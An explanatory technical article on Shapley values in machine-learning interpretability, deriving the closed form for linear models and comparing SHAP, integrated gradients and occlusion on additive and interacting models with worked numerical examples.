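# Shapley values for linear and additive models, with independent and with correlated features

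## How a prediction is divided among features

In machine learning, a Shapley value measures how much one input of a model contributed to one of its predictions. Lloyd Shapley proposed the idea in cooperative game theory in 1953 as a way to split a group's joint earnings among its members. Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko later applied it to machine-learning predictions, and *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) developed it into SHAP, a family of methods with its own software. A bank can use Shapley values to tell a rejected applicant what counted against them, and a biologist can use them to rank genes for further testing. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) examines both uses with real data.

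Shapley values are easiest to study in linear models, because one can check every step by hand. When the inputs are statistically independent, the values have an undisputed one-line formula. There are two versions of the Shapley value for correlated inputs, and researchers disagree about which to report.

The inputs of a model are called features. An attribution is the number a method assigns to one feature as its share of the difference between a prediction and a point of comparison, called the baseline. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, justify using a baseline by arguing that when people blame something for an outcome, they compare the outcome with what would have happened without it. For a network that recognises objects in photographs, they use an entirely black image. For tabular data, the usual choices include the all-zeros input, the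 mean of the data and a random draw from the training set, according to Sarpong and Commey (2026) in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. A baseline can therefore be a single input or a distribution of inputs.

One small example will serve throughout. The model has two features:

f(x₁, x₂) = 3·x₁ + x₂

In the data, x₁ has mean 4 and x₂ has mean 10, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The input to explain is (5, 12). Its prediction is 3·5 + 12 = 27, while the average prediction over the data is 3·4 + 10 = 22. An attribution method must divide the difference of 5 between the two features. Both features are above their means, x₁ by one standard deviation and x₂ by two, but x₁ has three times the weight of x₂. The correlation between x₁ and x₂ is left unspecified.

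### The Shapley value

A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a function v(S), which gives the amount that each group S of players, called a coalition, can earn on its own. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, puts the players in a random order, with all orders equally likely, and credits each player with the expected increase in v when that player joins those who came before.

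One of his examples is a market in gloves, where a matched pair is worth a dollar and an odd glove is worth nothing. Suppose one player owns a right glove and two others own a left glove each. The owner of the right glove arrives first in two of the six possible orders and completes a pair in the other four, so their value is two thirds of a dollar. Each owner of a left glove completes a pair only when they arrive second, after the right glove's owner. This happens in one order, so each has a value of one sixth of a dollar. The three values add up to one dollar, and most of it goes to the owner of the scarce right glove.

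To apply this to a model, as Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent*, set it out, one lets the features be the players and the prediction the payout. A coalition S is now a set of features treated as known, while the rest count as absent, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. With nothing known, v(∅) is the average prediction, 22 in the example. With everything known, v({1,2}) is the prediction itself, 27. The Shapley value of feature i is then

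φᵢ = the average, over all orders of arrival, of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

where S contains the features that arrived before i. Two features can arrive in only two orders, so the average has two terms:

φ₁ = ½·[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½·[v({1,2}) − v({2})]

φ₂ = ½·[v({2}) − v(∅)] + ½·[v({1,2}) − v({1})]

In the first line, the first bracket is what x₁ contributes when it is included first, and the second is what it contributes when x₂ is already included. Adding the two lines cancels v({1}) and v({2}) and leaves v({1,2}) − v(∅).

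With more features, several orders put the same set S in front of feature i, and it saves work to group them. Out of M! orders of M features, |S|!·(M − |S| − 1)! have exactly the members of S before i, where |S| is the number of features in S. The grouped formula is

φᵢ = Σ over all S without i of [ |S|!·(M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

For three features, the weights are 1/3 for adding a feature to the empty coalition, 1/6 for adding it to either one of the other two alone, and 1/3 for adding it to both. The number of coalitions doubles with each new feature, from four with two features to more than a million with twenty. General-purpose software therefore samples orders or coalitions.

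This rule has four properties that make it preferable to other ways of splitting the total, and Shapley proved that no other rule has all four. Efficiency means that the attributions sum to v(all features) − v(∅), which is 5 in the example. Symmetry means that two features receive the same attribution if they add the same amount to every coalition. The null player property means that a feature receives zero if it adds nothing to any coalition (many authors call such a feature a "dummy"). Linearity means that if v is a weighted sum of two value functions, each attribution is the same weighted sum of the attributions under those two functions.

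Sarpong and Commey outline the uniqueness proof. It starts with a game in which a coalition earns 1 if it contains every member of a chosen group T and 0 otherwise. Players outside T receive nothing by the null-player property, and members of T share the 1 equally by symmetry and efficiency. Every value function with v(∅) = 0 is a weighted sum of such games, so linearity determines its attributions. A model's average prediction, v(∅), is rarely zero, but subtracting it from every v(S) leaves the differences in the formula unchanged.

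The theorem gives a unique way to divide the total once someone has chosen a value function v, but it doesn't determine which v to choose. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, point out that explaining a prediction involves both the model f and the value function v, and that the four properties are conditions on v. For example, a feature that f ignores need not be a null player in v.

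### Two meanings of an absent feature

The choice arises because most models cannot run on part of an input. To find v({1}) in the example one has to put x₁ = 5 into 3·x₁ + x₂ and do something about x₂. There are two main proposals. Write xₛ for the input's own values on the known features, and Xₛ and Xᵣ for the known and the remaining features of a case drawn at random from the data:

interventional: v(S) = E[ f(xₛ, Xᵣ) ]

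conditional: v(S) = E[ f(xₛ, Xᵣ) | Xₛ = xₛ ]

The interventional value function draws the absent features independently of the known ones. If x₁ = 5 is known, one takes rows from the training data, sets x₁ to 5 in each, runs the model and averages the outputs. This ignores anything that x₁ = 5 might suggest about x₂. The absent features keep their dependence on one another because each row supplies all of them together. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes a variant that also removes this dependence by drawing each absent feature separately.

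The conditional value function draws the absent features from their distribution given the known ones. If x₁ is 5, it averages the model's output only over cases in which x₁ is 5. If those cases tend to have a high x₂, the average includes that tendency, and v({1}) is what a person who knew only x₁ would expect the model to predict. This takes more work because two rows seldom have exactly the same value of a continuous feature, so the analyst has to estimate how the absent features are distributed given the known ones, for every coalition. Aas and colleagues devote most of their paper to ways of making these estimates.

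Both functions start at v(∅) = 22 and end at v({1,2}) = 27, so both divide a difference of 5 between the two features. They can differ only in v({1}) and v({2}). The functions are equal when the features are independent, because the known feature's value then carries no information about the absent one, but they can give different attributions when the features are correlated.

Chen and colleagues call the conditional version "observational", and many papers call the interventional one "marginal" because it draws from the marginal distribution. The word "interventional" comes from causal inference, where setting a variable to 5 is different from observing that it equals 5. The term "SHAP values" can refer to either version. Lundberg and Lee defined them with the conditional expectation, then approximated it with the interventional one by assuming independent features. Current practice leans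 towards the interventional version. In *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, Gnasso (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version for models built from decision trees, use the interventional value function by default, but adds that the choice is "not a settled matter" and that the two versions estimate different quantities.

A simpler value function uses one baseline input b instead of a distribution. Every absent feature takes its value from b, so v(S) = f(xₛ, bᵣ). Sundararajan and Najmi call the result Baseline Shapley. Averaging the attributions over baselines drawn at random from the data gives the interventional Shapley value, because Shapley values are linear in the value function. This lets one compare Shapley values with methods that accept only a single baseline.

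### Interactions, integrated gradients and occlusion

A linear model is a constant plus a weight times each feature:

f(x) = c + w₁·x₁ + … + w_M·x_M

An additive model replaces each straight line with any function of that one feature:

f(x) = c + g₁(x₁) + … + g_M(x_M)

Each g can be nonlinear or discontinuous, as long as it takes a single feature. Additive models have no interactions. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, say two features interact when the effect of changing one on the output depends on the value of the other. Raising x₁ by 1 always adds 3 to 3·x₁ + x₂, but it adds x₂ to x₁·x₂, so only the second model has an interaction. In a smooth model, two features interact if the second derivative with respect to both is nonzero somewhere in the region where inputs occur.

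Interaction and correlation are easy to confuse. An interaction between features is part of the model and can be found from the formula for f alone, while their correlation depends only on the data. The running example has no interaction, but its two features may be strongly correlated.

Shapley values have competitors that cost less to compute. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed integrated gradients for neural networks. One moves in a straight line from the baseline b to the input x, averages the slope of the model with respect to feature i along the way, and multiplies by the distance the feature has travelled:

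IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α·(x − b)) dα

The attributions add up to f(x) − f(b), a property similar to the efficiency property of Shapley values. The method needs a model with usable gradients, so it doesn't work for decision trees, whose output changes in steps.

Occlusion is older and cruder. One replaces a single feature with its baseline value and records the change in the prediction:

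Occlusionᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by bᵢ)

The name "occlusion" comes from image recognition, where Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus slid a grey patch across a photograph and watched how the network's score changed. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use a baseline of zero for each feature. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, group occlusion with SHAP because both remove features and measure the effect. Occlusion removes features one at a time, while SHAP combines the effects over many coalitions. Occlusion therefore records only what each feature adds when it arrives last, and these amounts need not add up to the whole difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction.

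Sarpong and Commey use x₁·x₂ at the input (1, 1) to show how much the baseline matters. With the baseline (0, 0), the prediction rises from 0 to 1. Changing either feature alone leaves the product at 0, so Baseline Shapley gives each feature ½. Integrated gradients give the same result, because the slope with respect to x₁ is x₂, which rises from 0 to 1 along the line from the baseline to the input and averages ½. Occlusion gives each feature 1, because resetting either one to its baseline value brings the product down to 0. Its attributions therefore total 2, although the prediction changes by only 1. With the baseline (1, 0), all three methods give 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, because x₁ now equals its baseline value and only x₂ changes.

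For the running example, the obvious single baseline is the pair of means, (4, 10). The model's output there is 22, which is also the average prediction, so methods that use this one point and methods that average over the data divide the same difference of 5 among the features. This match depends on the model being linear. For the additive model f(x) = x², with a feature of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the output at the mean is 0, while the average output is 1.

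## The closed form for linear models

For a linear model, the Shapley formula reduces to a single line. Each feature's attribution is its weight times its distance from its mean:

φᵢ = wᵢ·(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ])

Interventional Shapley values always have this form when the model is linear. Conditional ones have it when the features are independent.

### The derivation

Suppose first that the features are independent, so that the two value functions are equal. When only the features in S are known, each of them contributes wⱼ·xⱼ to the output, while the absent features vary from case to case. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so each absent feature contributes its weight times its mean:

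v(S) = c + Σ over j in S of wⱼ·xⱼ + Σ over j not in S of wⱼ·E[Xⱼ]

Now let feature i join S. Its term moves from the second sum to the first, where wᵢ·xᵢ replaces wᵢ·E[Xᵢ]. Every other term stays as it was, so

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = wᵢ·(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ])

The right-hand side doesn't depend on S, so feature i adds the same amount in every order, and the average over all orders is that amount. The grouped formula gives the same result because its weights add to 1 (for three features, 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/3). The intercept c cancels, so it has no effect on any attribution.

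In the running example, where f(x₁, x₂) = 3·x₁ + x₂, v(∅) is 22 and v({1,2}) is 27. The other two coalitions can now be filled in:

v({1}) = 3·5 + 10 = 25

v({2}) = 3·4 + 12 = 24

If x₁ arrives first, it raises the expected output from 22 to 25, and if it arrives second, from 24 to 27, so it adds 3 in both orders. Feature x₂ adds 2 in both orders, from 22 to 24 or from 25 to 27. The attributions are therefore 3 and 2, which add up to the difference of 5. Integrated gradients and occlusion also give 3 and 2 when the two means are the baseline.

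For a model with twenty features, the formula needs only twenty subtractions and twenty multiplications, with no coalitions to evaluate. Software that samples feature orders also gets the exact answer from a single order. Chen and colleagues saw this in a simulation with weights 1, 2 and 3, features of mean zero and the input (1, 1, 1). With independent features, their estimates of the conditional values were 1, 2 and 3 from the start, with no variation between runs. When the features were correlated, the estimates varied and took longer to settle.

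### Where the derivation needs independence

The derivation uses independence in only one step, where it sets the expected value of an absent feature, given the known features, to its ordinary mean. The interventional value function does this by definition, because it draws the absent features without regard to the known ones. The closed form therefore holds for interventional Shapley values however strongly the features are correlated. In the running example, the interventional values are 3 and 2 for any correlation between x₁ and x₂.

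The conditional value function does need the independence assumption. Its v({1}) is 15 plus the average of x₂ among cases where x₁ = 5. If the features are independent, that average equals the overall average of 10, so v({1}) is again 25. A weaker condition, mean independence, is enough. It requires only that knowing some features does not change the expected value of another. If the average of x₂ among cases where x₁ = 5 is above or below 10, v({1}) is no longer 25 and the conditional attributions generally change.

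### Origins of the formula

*Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2014) starts with a linear model before presenting the general method. It defines a feature's contribution as wᵢ·xᵢ − wᵢ·E[Xᵢ] and calls this the feature's "situational importance", a term from earlier work. The paper's example is 2·x₁ − 3·x₂ + 4, with both features spread evenly between −1 and 1. At the input (½, ⅓), the contributions are 1 and −1. They cancel out, so the prediction equals the average, 4.

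They then looked for a method that would agree with this formula on linear models and also work when features interact. Changing one feature at a time can miss interactions. In the model "x₁ or x₂", where each feature is 0 or 1, the input (1, 1) gives 1, and changing either feature alone leaves the output at 1, so both features would receive zero. They therefore considered every subset of features, which leads to the Shapley value. They had already worked through the same example in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (2010). If each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the average output is ¾. Knowing that either feature is 1 raises the expected output to 1, so the two features share the difference of ¼ and receive ⅛ each.

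Lundberg and Lee included the linear formula in their 2017 paper as a corollary, under the name Linear SHAP, and credited it to Štrumbelj and Kononenko. Their corollary mistakenly uses the model's intercept as the starting value to which one adds the attributions. This is correct only if the weighted means sum to zero, as they do when every feature is centred. In the running example, the intercept is 0 and the attributions are 3 and 2, which gives 5, but the prediction is 27. The starting value should be the average prediction, 22. Aas and colleagues correctly give it as the intercept plus the sum of each weight times its feature's mean, and their appendix contains a full proof for independent features, similar to the derivation above. Chen and colleagues later stated the formula for interventional values in general.

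### How an attribution differs from a weight

A feature's attribution can differ from one prediction to the next, even though its weight in the model stays the same. In the running example, x₁ has three times the weight of x₂ but only one and a half times its attribution, because x₂ is further from its mean. At the input (3, 12), x₁ would be below its mean and have an attribution of −3.

At (4, 12), x₁ would receive zero. Any feature at its mean receives zero, however large its weight, because learning its value doesn't change the expected prediction. A zero attribution therefore doesn't show that the model ignores the feature.

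The sign of an attribution can also differ from the sign of the weight. If a credit model gives debt a negative weight, an applicant with less debt than average receives a positive attribution for debt, because the weight and the difference from the mean are both negative.

Changing a feature's units changes its weight but not its attribution. Suppose x₁ is a temperature, and we convert it from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The weight falls from 3 to about 1.67, because a Fahrenheit degree is smaller. The distance from the mean grows from 1 degree to 1.8 degrees, so their product, the attribution, is still 3. Multiplying the weight by the value itself, without subtracting the mean, would give 15 in Celsius and about 68 in Fahrenheit, because the two scales have different zero points.

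Features can be compared across a whole dataset by averaging the absolute values of their attributions, as Chen and colleagues do to rank genes. The signed attributions would average to zero, because each feature's deviations from its mean do. In a linear model, the average absolute attribution is the absolute weight times the feature's average distance from its mean. Štrumbelj and Kononenko note that the weight alone can measure overall importance if the features are standardised, meaning rescaled to the same mean and spread.

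### Log-odds and probabilities

The closed form applies to the log-odds that logistic regression computes but not to the probability, even though logistic regression is often called a linear model. The log-odds of an outcome are the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that it happens and the probability that it doesn't. The model computes them as a weighted sum of the features, then converts them to a probability using an S-shaped curve, which makes the probability nonlinear in the features.

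To see the difference in a small model, let the log-odds be x₁ + x₂, where the features are independent and each is 0, 1 or 2 with equal chance. Each feature has a mean of 1, so the average log-odds is 2. The average probability over the nine possible inputs is 83.2%. The table gives the attributions for three inputs, and the attributions for the probability are in percentage points.

| Input | Log-odds: x₁, x₂ | Probability | Probability: x₁, x₂ |
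|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 1, 1 | 98.2% | 7.5, 7.5 |
| (2, 0) | 1, −1 | 88.1% | 14.1, −9.3 |
| (1, 1) | 0, 0 | 88.1% | 2.4, 2.4 |

In the first two rows x₁ has the same value and the same log-odds attribution, but its probability attribution nearly doubles when x₂ falls from 2 to 0. The increase comes from the order in which x₂ is known first. If x₂ is 2, the expected probability is already 93.8%, and x₁ raises it by only 4.4 points. If x₂ is 0, the expected probability is 70.4%, and x₁ raises it by 17.7 points. When x₁ is known first, it adds 10.6 points in both cases. The logistic curve is steep in the middle and flat near 100%, so the features interact on the probability scale even though they don't on the log-odds scale.

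In the last row, both features are at their means, but each receives 2.4 points. Above 50% the curve flattens as it rises, so low values of a feature reduce the probability by more than high values increase it. The average probability is therefore lower than the probability at the average input, and the two features share the difference. If x₁ were slightly below its mean, its attribution would be negative for the log-odds but still positive for the probability.

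Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, derived these effects for two independent, normally distributed features. Each feature's attribution for the probability depends on the other feature's value and on both variances, as well as on the means. For a third output, the decision to accept or reject, the attributions jump at the cut-off, so two almost identical applicants on either side of it can receive very different explanations. The sign of a feature's attribution and which feature matters most can differ between the three outputs, even though all of them come from the same model.

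A formula from Goldwasser and Hooker (2023), in *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates*, shows where the variances come from. They replace a curved model with a quadratic approximation around the input and find its interventional Shapley values exactly:

φⱼ = fⱼ·(xⱼ − μⱼ) − ½·(xⱼ − μⱼ)·Σₖ fⱼₖ·(xₖ − μₖ) − ½·Σₖ fⱼₖ·σⱼₖ

μ is a mean, fⱼ is the slope of the model with respect to feature j, fⱼₖ is a second derivative, and σⱼₖ is the covariance of features j and k (the variance when j = k). The first term is the closed form, with the slope in place of the weight. A linear model's second derivatives are zero, so the other two terms vanish. In a curved model, the second term depends on the values of other features and the third on the variances. When every feature is at its mean, only the third term is left. For the input (1, 1) in the table, it comes to 2.7 points, close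 to the exact 2.4.

Goldwasser and Hooker use this formula to improve Shapley value estimates for complex models. They approximate the model with a simpler one whose exact Shapley values the formula gives, and estimate the values of both from the same sampled coalitions. They then use the known error in the approximation's estimates to correct the model's estimates. This reduced the variance by as much as 90%.

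Neither scale is right for every purpose. Aas and colleagues point out that some of the attributions for a probability can sum to less than 0 or more than 1, which cannot be a probability. Log-odds add up more naturally, but few people can judge what an extra 0.7 of log-odds means. Aas and colleagues consider the choice more practical than mathematical. A bank that wants to estimate how many of its borrowers will default has a reason to explain probabilities, but it then has to give up the closed form.

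### The background sample

The formula also requires the mean of each feature, which analysts compute from a dataset they choose, called the background sample. If the mean of feature i rises by d, its attribution falls by wᵢ·d in every prediction. The average prediction rises by the same amount, so the average and the attributions still sum to the model's prediction, and nothing in the output shows that the mean has changed.

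Chance alone can shift the mean. In the running example both features have a standard deviation of 1, so each feature's mean over 100 randomly chosen rows is typically off by about 0.1. The attribution of x₁ is then off by about 0.3 and that of x₂ by about 0.1. Halving these errors takes four times as many rows.

Deliberately changing the background can matter far more. Suppose x₁ is income and the bank compares the applicant only with approved borrowers, whose mean income is 6. The attribution of x₁ changes from 3 to −3. Both numbers are correct, because the applicant earns more than the average person in the data but less than the average approved borrower. In their 2010 paper, Štrumbelj and Kononenko gave every possible value of a feature equal weight, regardless of how often it occurs. If x₁ could be any whole number from 0 to 10, its mean would then be 5 and its attribution zero.

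### The SHAP linear explainer

`LinearExplainer` is the SHAP software's class for linear models. According to its documentation, a feature's interventional attribution is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean in the background data. The documentation qualifies this formula with "assuming features are independent", but interventional values for a linear model don't need that assumption. For a logistic regression, the formula gives the attribution in log-odds.

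The user chooses between the two value functions with a masker, an object that determines how the software fills in absent features. The `Independent` and `Partition` maskers give interventional values, and the `Impute` masker gives conditional ones. An older option, `feature_perturbation`, serves the same purpose but is deprecated, and the developers plan to remove it. For conditional values, the explainer estimates a matrix that accounts for the correlations, using 1,000 samples by default, and can then use it for any number of predictions.

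By default, the `Independent` masker in SHAP keeps at most 100 background rows, which may be fewer than many users expect, and draws a random subsample from any larger dataset. This limit makes sense for models that SHAP has to run once for every row, but a linear model needs only the mean, which is quick to compute even from millions of rows. In the online thread *SHAP values for linear model different from those calculated manually*, a user's manual calculation didn't match SHAP's output because the masker's mean differed from the mean of the full data. Version 0.52.0, released in May 2026, logs a message when it subsamples the background data, according to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026). Users can avoid the problem by raising the limit, or by computing the mean and covariance from all their data and passing those to the explainer.

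## Why SHAP, integrated gradients and occlusion agree on additive models

In the running example, Shapley values, integrated gradients and occlusion all gave 3 and 2. The same agreement holds for every additive model, however curved its parts are. Let the model be

f(x) = c + g₁(x₁) + … + g_M(x_M)

and let all three methods compare the input x with the same single baseline b. Each method then gives feature i the attribution

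φᵢ = gᵢ(xᵢ) − gᵢ(bᵢ)

On an additive model, SHAP, integrated gradients and occlusion with the same baseline all give a feature the change in its own term when the feature moves from its baseline value to its actual value. For a linear model this is wᵢ·(xᵢ − bᵢ), which is the closed form wᵢ·(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]) with the baseline in place of the mean. SHAP with a single baseline is called Baseline Shapley, and the proofs below start with that case.

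### The proofs

Occlusion resets feature i to its baseline value bᵢ, keeps the other features fixed, and subtracts the new prediction from the original. Every term of f except gᵢ is the same in both predictions and cancels, so the attribution is gᵢ(xᵢ) − gᵢ(bᵢ).

The derivation for linear models also works for Baseline Shapley, with gᵢ replacing the straight line and the baseline value bᵢ replacing the mean. Whatever order the features are added in, adding feature i changes its own term from gᵢ(bᵢ) to gᵢ(xᵢ) and leaves the other terms unchanged.

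For integrated gradients, the slope of f with respect to xᵢ is gᵢ′(xᵢ), which doesn't depend on the other features. The formula therefore reduces to an integral over one variable:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ gᵢ′(bᵢ + α·(xᵢ − bᵢ)) dα = gᵢ(xᵢ) − gᵢ(bᵢ)

The last step is the fundamental theorem of calculus: the average slope times the distance is the total rise.

Only this third proof needs a smoothness condition, which is that gᵢ must be absolutely continuous between bᵢ and xᵢ. This means that integrating its slope gives its total change. The function can still have kinks. For example, the ReLU function g(x) = max(0, x), used in many neural networks, has a kink at 0. With a baseline of −1 and an input of 2, its slope is 0 for the first third of the way and 1 for the rest, so the average slope is ⅔. Multiplying this by the distance of 3 gives 2, which equals g(2) − g(−1).

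The proof fails if g has jumps. If g is 0 below 3 and 1 above it, moving from 0 to 5 raises the output by 1. Shapley values and occlusion both give 1, but integrated gradients give 0, because the slope is zero everywhere except at the jump. Sundararajan and colleagues require the model to be continuous, with a slope whose discontinuities have measure zero, and note that networks made of sigmoids, ReLUs and pooling operators qualify. This condition isn't quite enough, because the Cantor function meets it and climbs from 0 to 1 with a slope of zero almost everywhere, so integrated gradients would give 0 instead of 1. Such a function is unlikely to appear in a trained model.

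SHAP, integrated gradients and occlusion agree on additive models because they share three properties. Each method is linear in the model, so the attributions for f are the sums of the attributions for its separate terms. Each gives zero to a feature that a term doesn't contain. And when a function has only one feature, each assigns the function's whole change to that feature. Occlusion's attributions don't always sum to the change in a model's output, but they do for an additive model because each of its terms depends on only one feature.

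Geometrically, the baseline and the input are opposite corners of a box with one dimension per feature. Integrated gradients follow the diagonal between them. Shapley values average over all the routes along the edges, changing one feature at a time, and occlusion measures only the last edge of a route. In an additive model, moving a feature from its baseline value to its input value changes the output by the same amount whatever values the other features have, so all three methods give that feature the same attribution.

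Using occlusion on an additive model can save a lot of computation. With twenty features, occlusion runs the model 21 times and, if the model is additive, gives the same answer as a Shapley calculation over every coalition. Sundararajan and colleagues report that integrated gradients usually need 20 to 300 gradient evaluations to come within 5% of the exact total.

### Who stated the result

The result comes from several papers. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues stated the properties that the general argument uses, and noted that Shapley's method averages over routes along the edges. They were more interested in the differences between the two methods than in their agreement.

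Ancona and colleagues then explicitly stated an equivalence, but for linear models and a baseline of zero. They compared five methods: occlusion, integrated gradients, the gradient multiplied by the input, and LRP and DeepLIFT, which both pass a score backwards through a network. They did not include Shapley values. A method has the property they named Sensitivity-n if the attributions of any n features add up to the change in output when all n are set to zero. According to their proposition, all five methods have this property for every n only if the model is linear, in which case the methods are identical.

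Occlusion and integrated gradients pass the test for every n on any additive model, not just a linear one, because setting a group of features to zero removes each feature's own contribution. The gradient multiplied by the input generally fails on curved terms, because it uses only the slope at the input.

Ancona and colleagues also tested the property on trained networks. They drew a hundred random groups of n features from each input and correlated the summed attributions with the change in output. In a shallow network that classified film reviews, all the methods agreed, and the correlation was at its maximum for almost every group size. They inferred that each word contributed to the output independently of its context, so the network was close to linear.

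The statement for additive models in general appears in Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, which covers the two methods in its title. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, extended the Shapley half from a single baseline to a whole distribution. They proved that interventional Shapley values recover an additive model's terms, each shifted to average zero:

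φᵢ = gᵢ(xᵢ) − E[gᵢ(Xᵢ)]

This holds however strongly the features depend on one another. For conditional values, their proof needs independent features.

To test whether the software does this in practice, they trained an additive model on US census data and ran the default version of Kernel SHAP, which estimates interventional values from sampled coalitions. For the feature they plotted, the estimates lay almost exactly on the model's curve, including its abrupt steps.

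### Matching the baseline

The three methods agree only when they use the same baseline, and their common defaults differ. Ancona and colleagues set occluded features to zero, while SHAP's software averages over background rows. In the running example, f(x₁, x₂) = 3·x₁ + x₂ at (5, 12), all three methods attribute 15 to x₁ and 12 to x₂ with a zero baseline, and 3 and 2 with the mean baseline. An analyst who ran occlusion with a zero baseline and SHAP with background data might mistake the difference in baselines for a disagreement between the methods.

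The choice of baseline can even change which feature ranks first. At the input (4.5, 12), a zero baseline gives attributions of 13.5 for x₁ and 12 for x₂, so x₁ ranks first. The mean baseline gives 1.5 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, so x₂ ranks first.

As in the linear case, changing the baseline shifts a feature's attribution by the same amount for every input. So if one applicant's attribution for income is 6 higher than another's, it will still be 6 higher with any other baseline.

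The choice of baseline depends on the question. Ancona and colleagues describe a model of an investor's capital after ten years, 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the sums put into two investments. Zero is a natural baseline because it means not investing. If the investor puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the attributions are $105,000 and $10,000, the amounts that each investment produced. A baseline of zero makes less sense for a person's age or blood pressure. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that a lender explaining a refusal could choose a baseline that matches the applicant on everything the applicant cannot change. Age would then receive an attribution of zero, and only features the applicant can change could receive nonzero attributions.

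A less obvious mismatch occurs with curved terms, where a baseline at the mean can give a different attribution from a baseline distribution with that mean. Suppose the model is g(x) = x², x has mean 4 and variance 1 in the data, and the input to explain is x = 5. The average of x² is the square of the mean plus the variance, 16 + 1 = 17, whereas the value of x² at the mean is 16.

| Method | Calculation | Attribution |
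|---|---|---|
| Interventional SHAP over the data | 25 − 17 | 8 |
| Integrated gradients or occlusion from the mean | 25 − 16 | 9 |
| Gradient at the input times distance from the mean | 10 · 1 | 10 |

Goldwasser and Hooker's quadratic formula for interventional values, given earlier, explains the differences. Its first term is the gradient times the distance, which is 10. The second term subtracts 1 because the slope is smaller between 4 and 5 than at 5, leaving 9, the integrated gradients value. The third term subtracts half the second derivative times the variance, which is also 1, leaving the interventional value of 8.

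The last gap would be much wider if the standard deviation were 3 instead of 1, because the average of x² would then be 16 + 9 = 25. Interventional SHAP would give the feature zero, while integrated gradients and occlusion from the mean would still give 9. With an even larger standard deviation, the SHAP value would be negative even though the feature is above its mean and the model's output rises with it.

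Averaging over baselines removes the discrepancy. Suppose the data consist of equal numbers of 3s and 5s, which have mean 4 and variance 1. Integrated gradients give 25 − 9 = 16 from a baseline of 3 and 0 from a baseline of 5. The average is 8, the same as interventional SHAP, and occlusion also averages to 8. GradientSHAP, as Sarpong and Commey describe it, estimates this average by sampling. It repeatedly draws a baseline from the data and a random point on the line from that baseline to the input, then multiplies the gradient at that point by the difference between the input and the baseline.

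A single baseline can also give the same attributions as averaging over the distribution, if each feature's baseline value is a point where its term equals its average. In the example, x² averages 17, so the baseline is √17, or about 4.12. Every continuous term of an additive model has such a point somewhere in the range of its feature. But finding it requires knowing the term, and a different model fitted to the same data would need a different baseline.

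These differences don't arise in linear models. A linear model's average output equals its output at the average input, so using the mean as the baseline gives the same result as using the whole distribution. The slope is also the same everywhere, so the gradient at the input equals the average gradient along the path. All three rows of the table would hold the same number. An analyst who tests an attribution pipeline on a linear model therefore won't notice if it mixes the two kinds of baseline.

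### Why interactions must be absent

When features interact, the effect of changing one depends on the values of the others, so the path from baseline to input affects the attributions. The three methods then divide the features' joint effect differently. The table uses a baseline of zero throughout, so the change to be explained is the model's output at the input.

| Model | Input | Change | Occlusion | Baseline Shapley | Integrated gradients |
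|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁·x₂ | (2, 3) | 6 | 6, 6 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| x₁·x₂² | (3, 2) | 12 | 12, 12 | 6, 6 | 4, 8 |
| min(x₁, x₂) | (1, 3) | 1 | 1, 1 | ½, ½ | 1, 0 |
| (x₁ + x₂)³ | (5, 1) | 216 | 215, 91 | 170, 46 | 180, 36 |

The last row, an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, has both individual effects and an interaction. Moving x₁ alone from 0 to 5 raises the cube to 125, and moving x₂ alone raises it to 1. Moving both raises it to 216, so 90 comes from the interaction. Bordt and von Luxburg show that Shapley values always split an interaction evenly among the features that take part in it, so x₁ gets 125 + 45 = 170 and x₂ gets 1 + 45 = 46. Occlusion credits the whole interaction to each feature, so it counts the 90 twice and its attributions total 306. Integrated gradients give 55 of the 90 to x₁ and 35 to x₂. In the first two rows, moving either feature alone has no effect, so the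 interaction is the entire output.

Splitting each interaction evenly among its features hides information. Bordt and von Luxburg warn that a feature involved in one interaction worth 10 and another worth −10 can have a Shapley value of zero, even though the model uses it in both.

#### When integrated gradients and Shapley values still agree

In the first row, Shapley values and integrated gradients match despite the interaction. Feng and colleagues prove that they do so for the product of any number of features, from any baseline. On the straight path, each of the other features is a blend, (1 − α)·bⱼ + α·xⱼ. Multiplying these blends together gives one term for every coalition S, in which the members of S have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. The term's weight is α^|S|·(1 − α)^(M−|S|−1), and its average over the path is

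∫₀¹ α^|S|·(1 − α)^(M−|S|−1) dα = |S|!·(M − |S| − 1)! / M!

The right-hand side is the Shapley weight for that coalition. If each feature arrives at a random time between 0 and 1, the expression inside the integral is the probability that every feature in S, and none of the other features, has arrived by time α.

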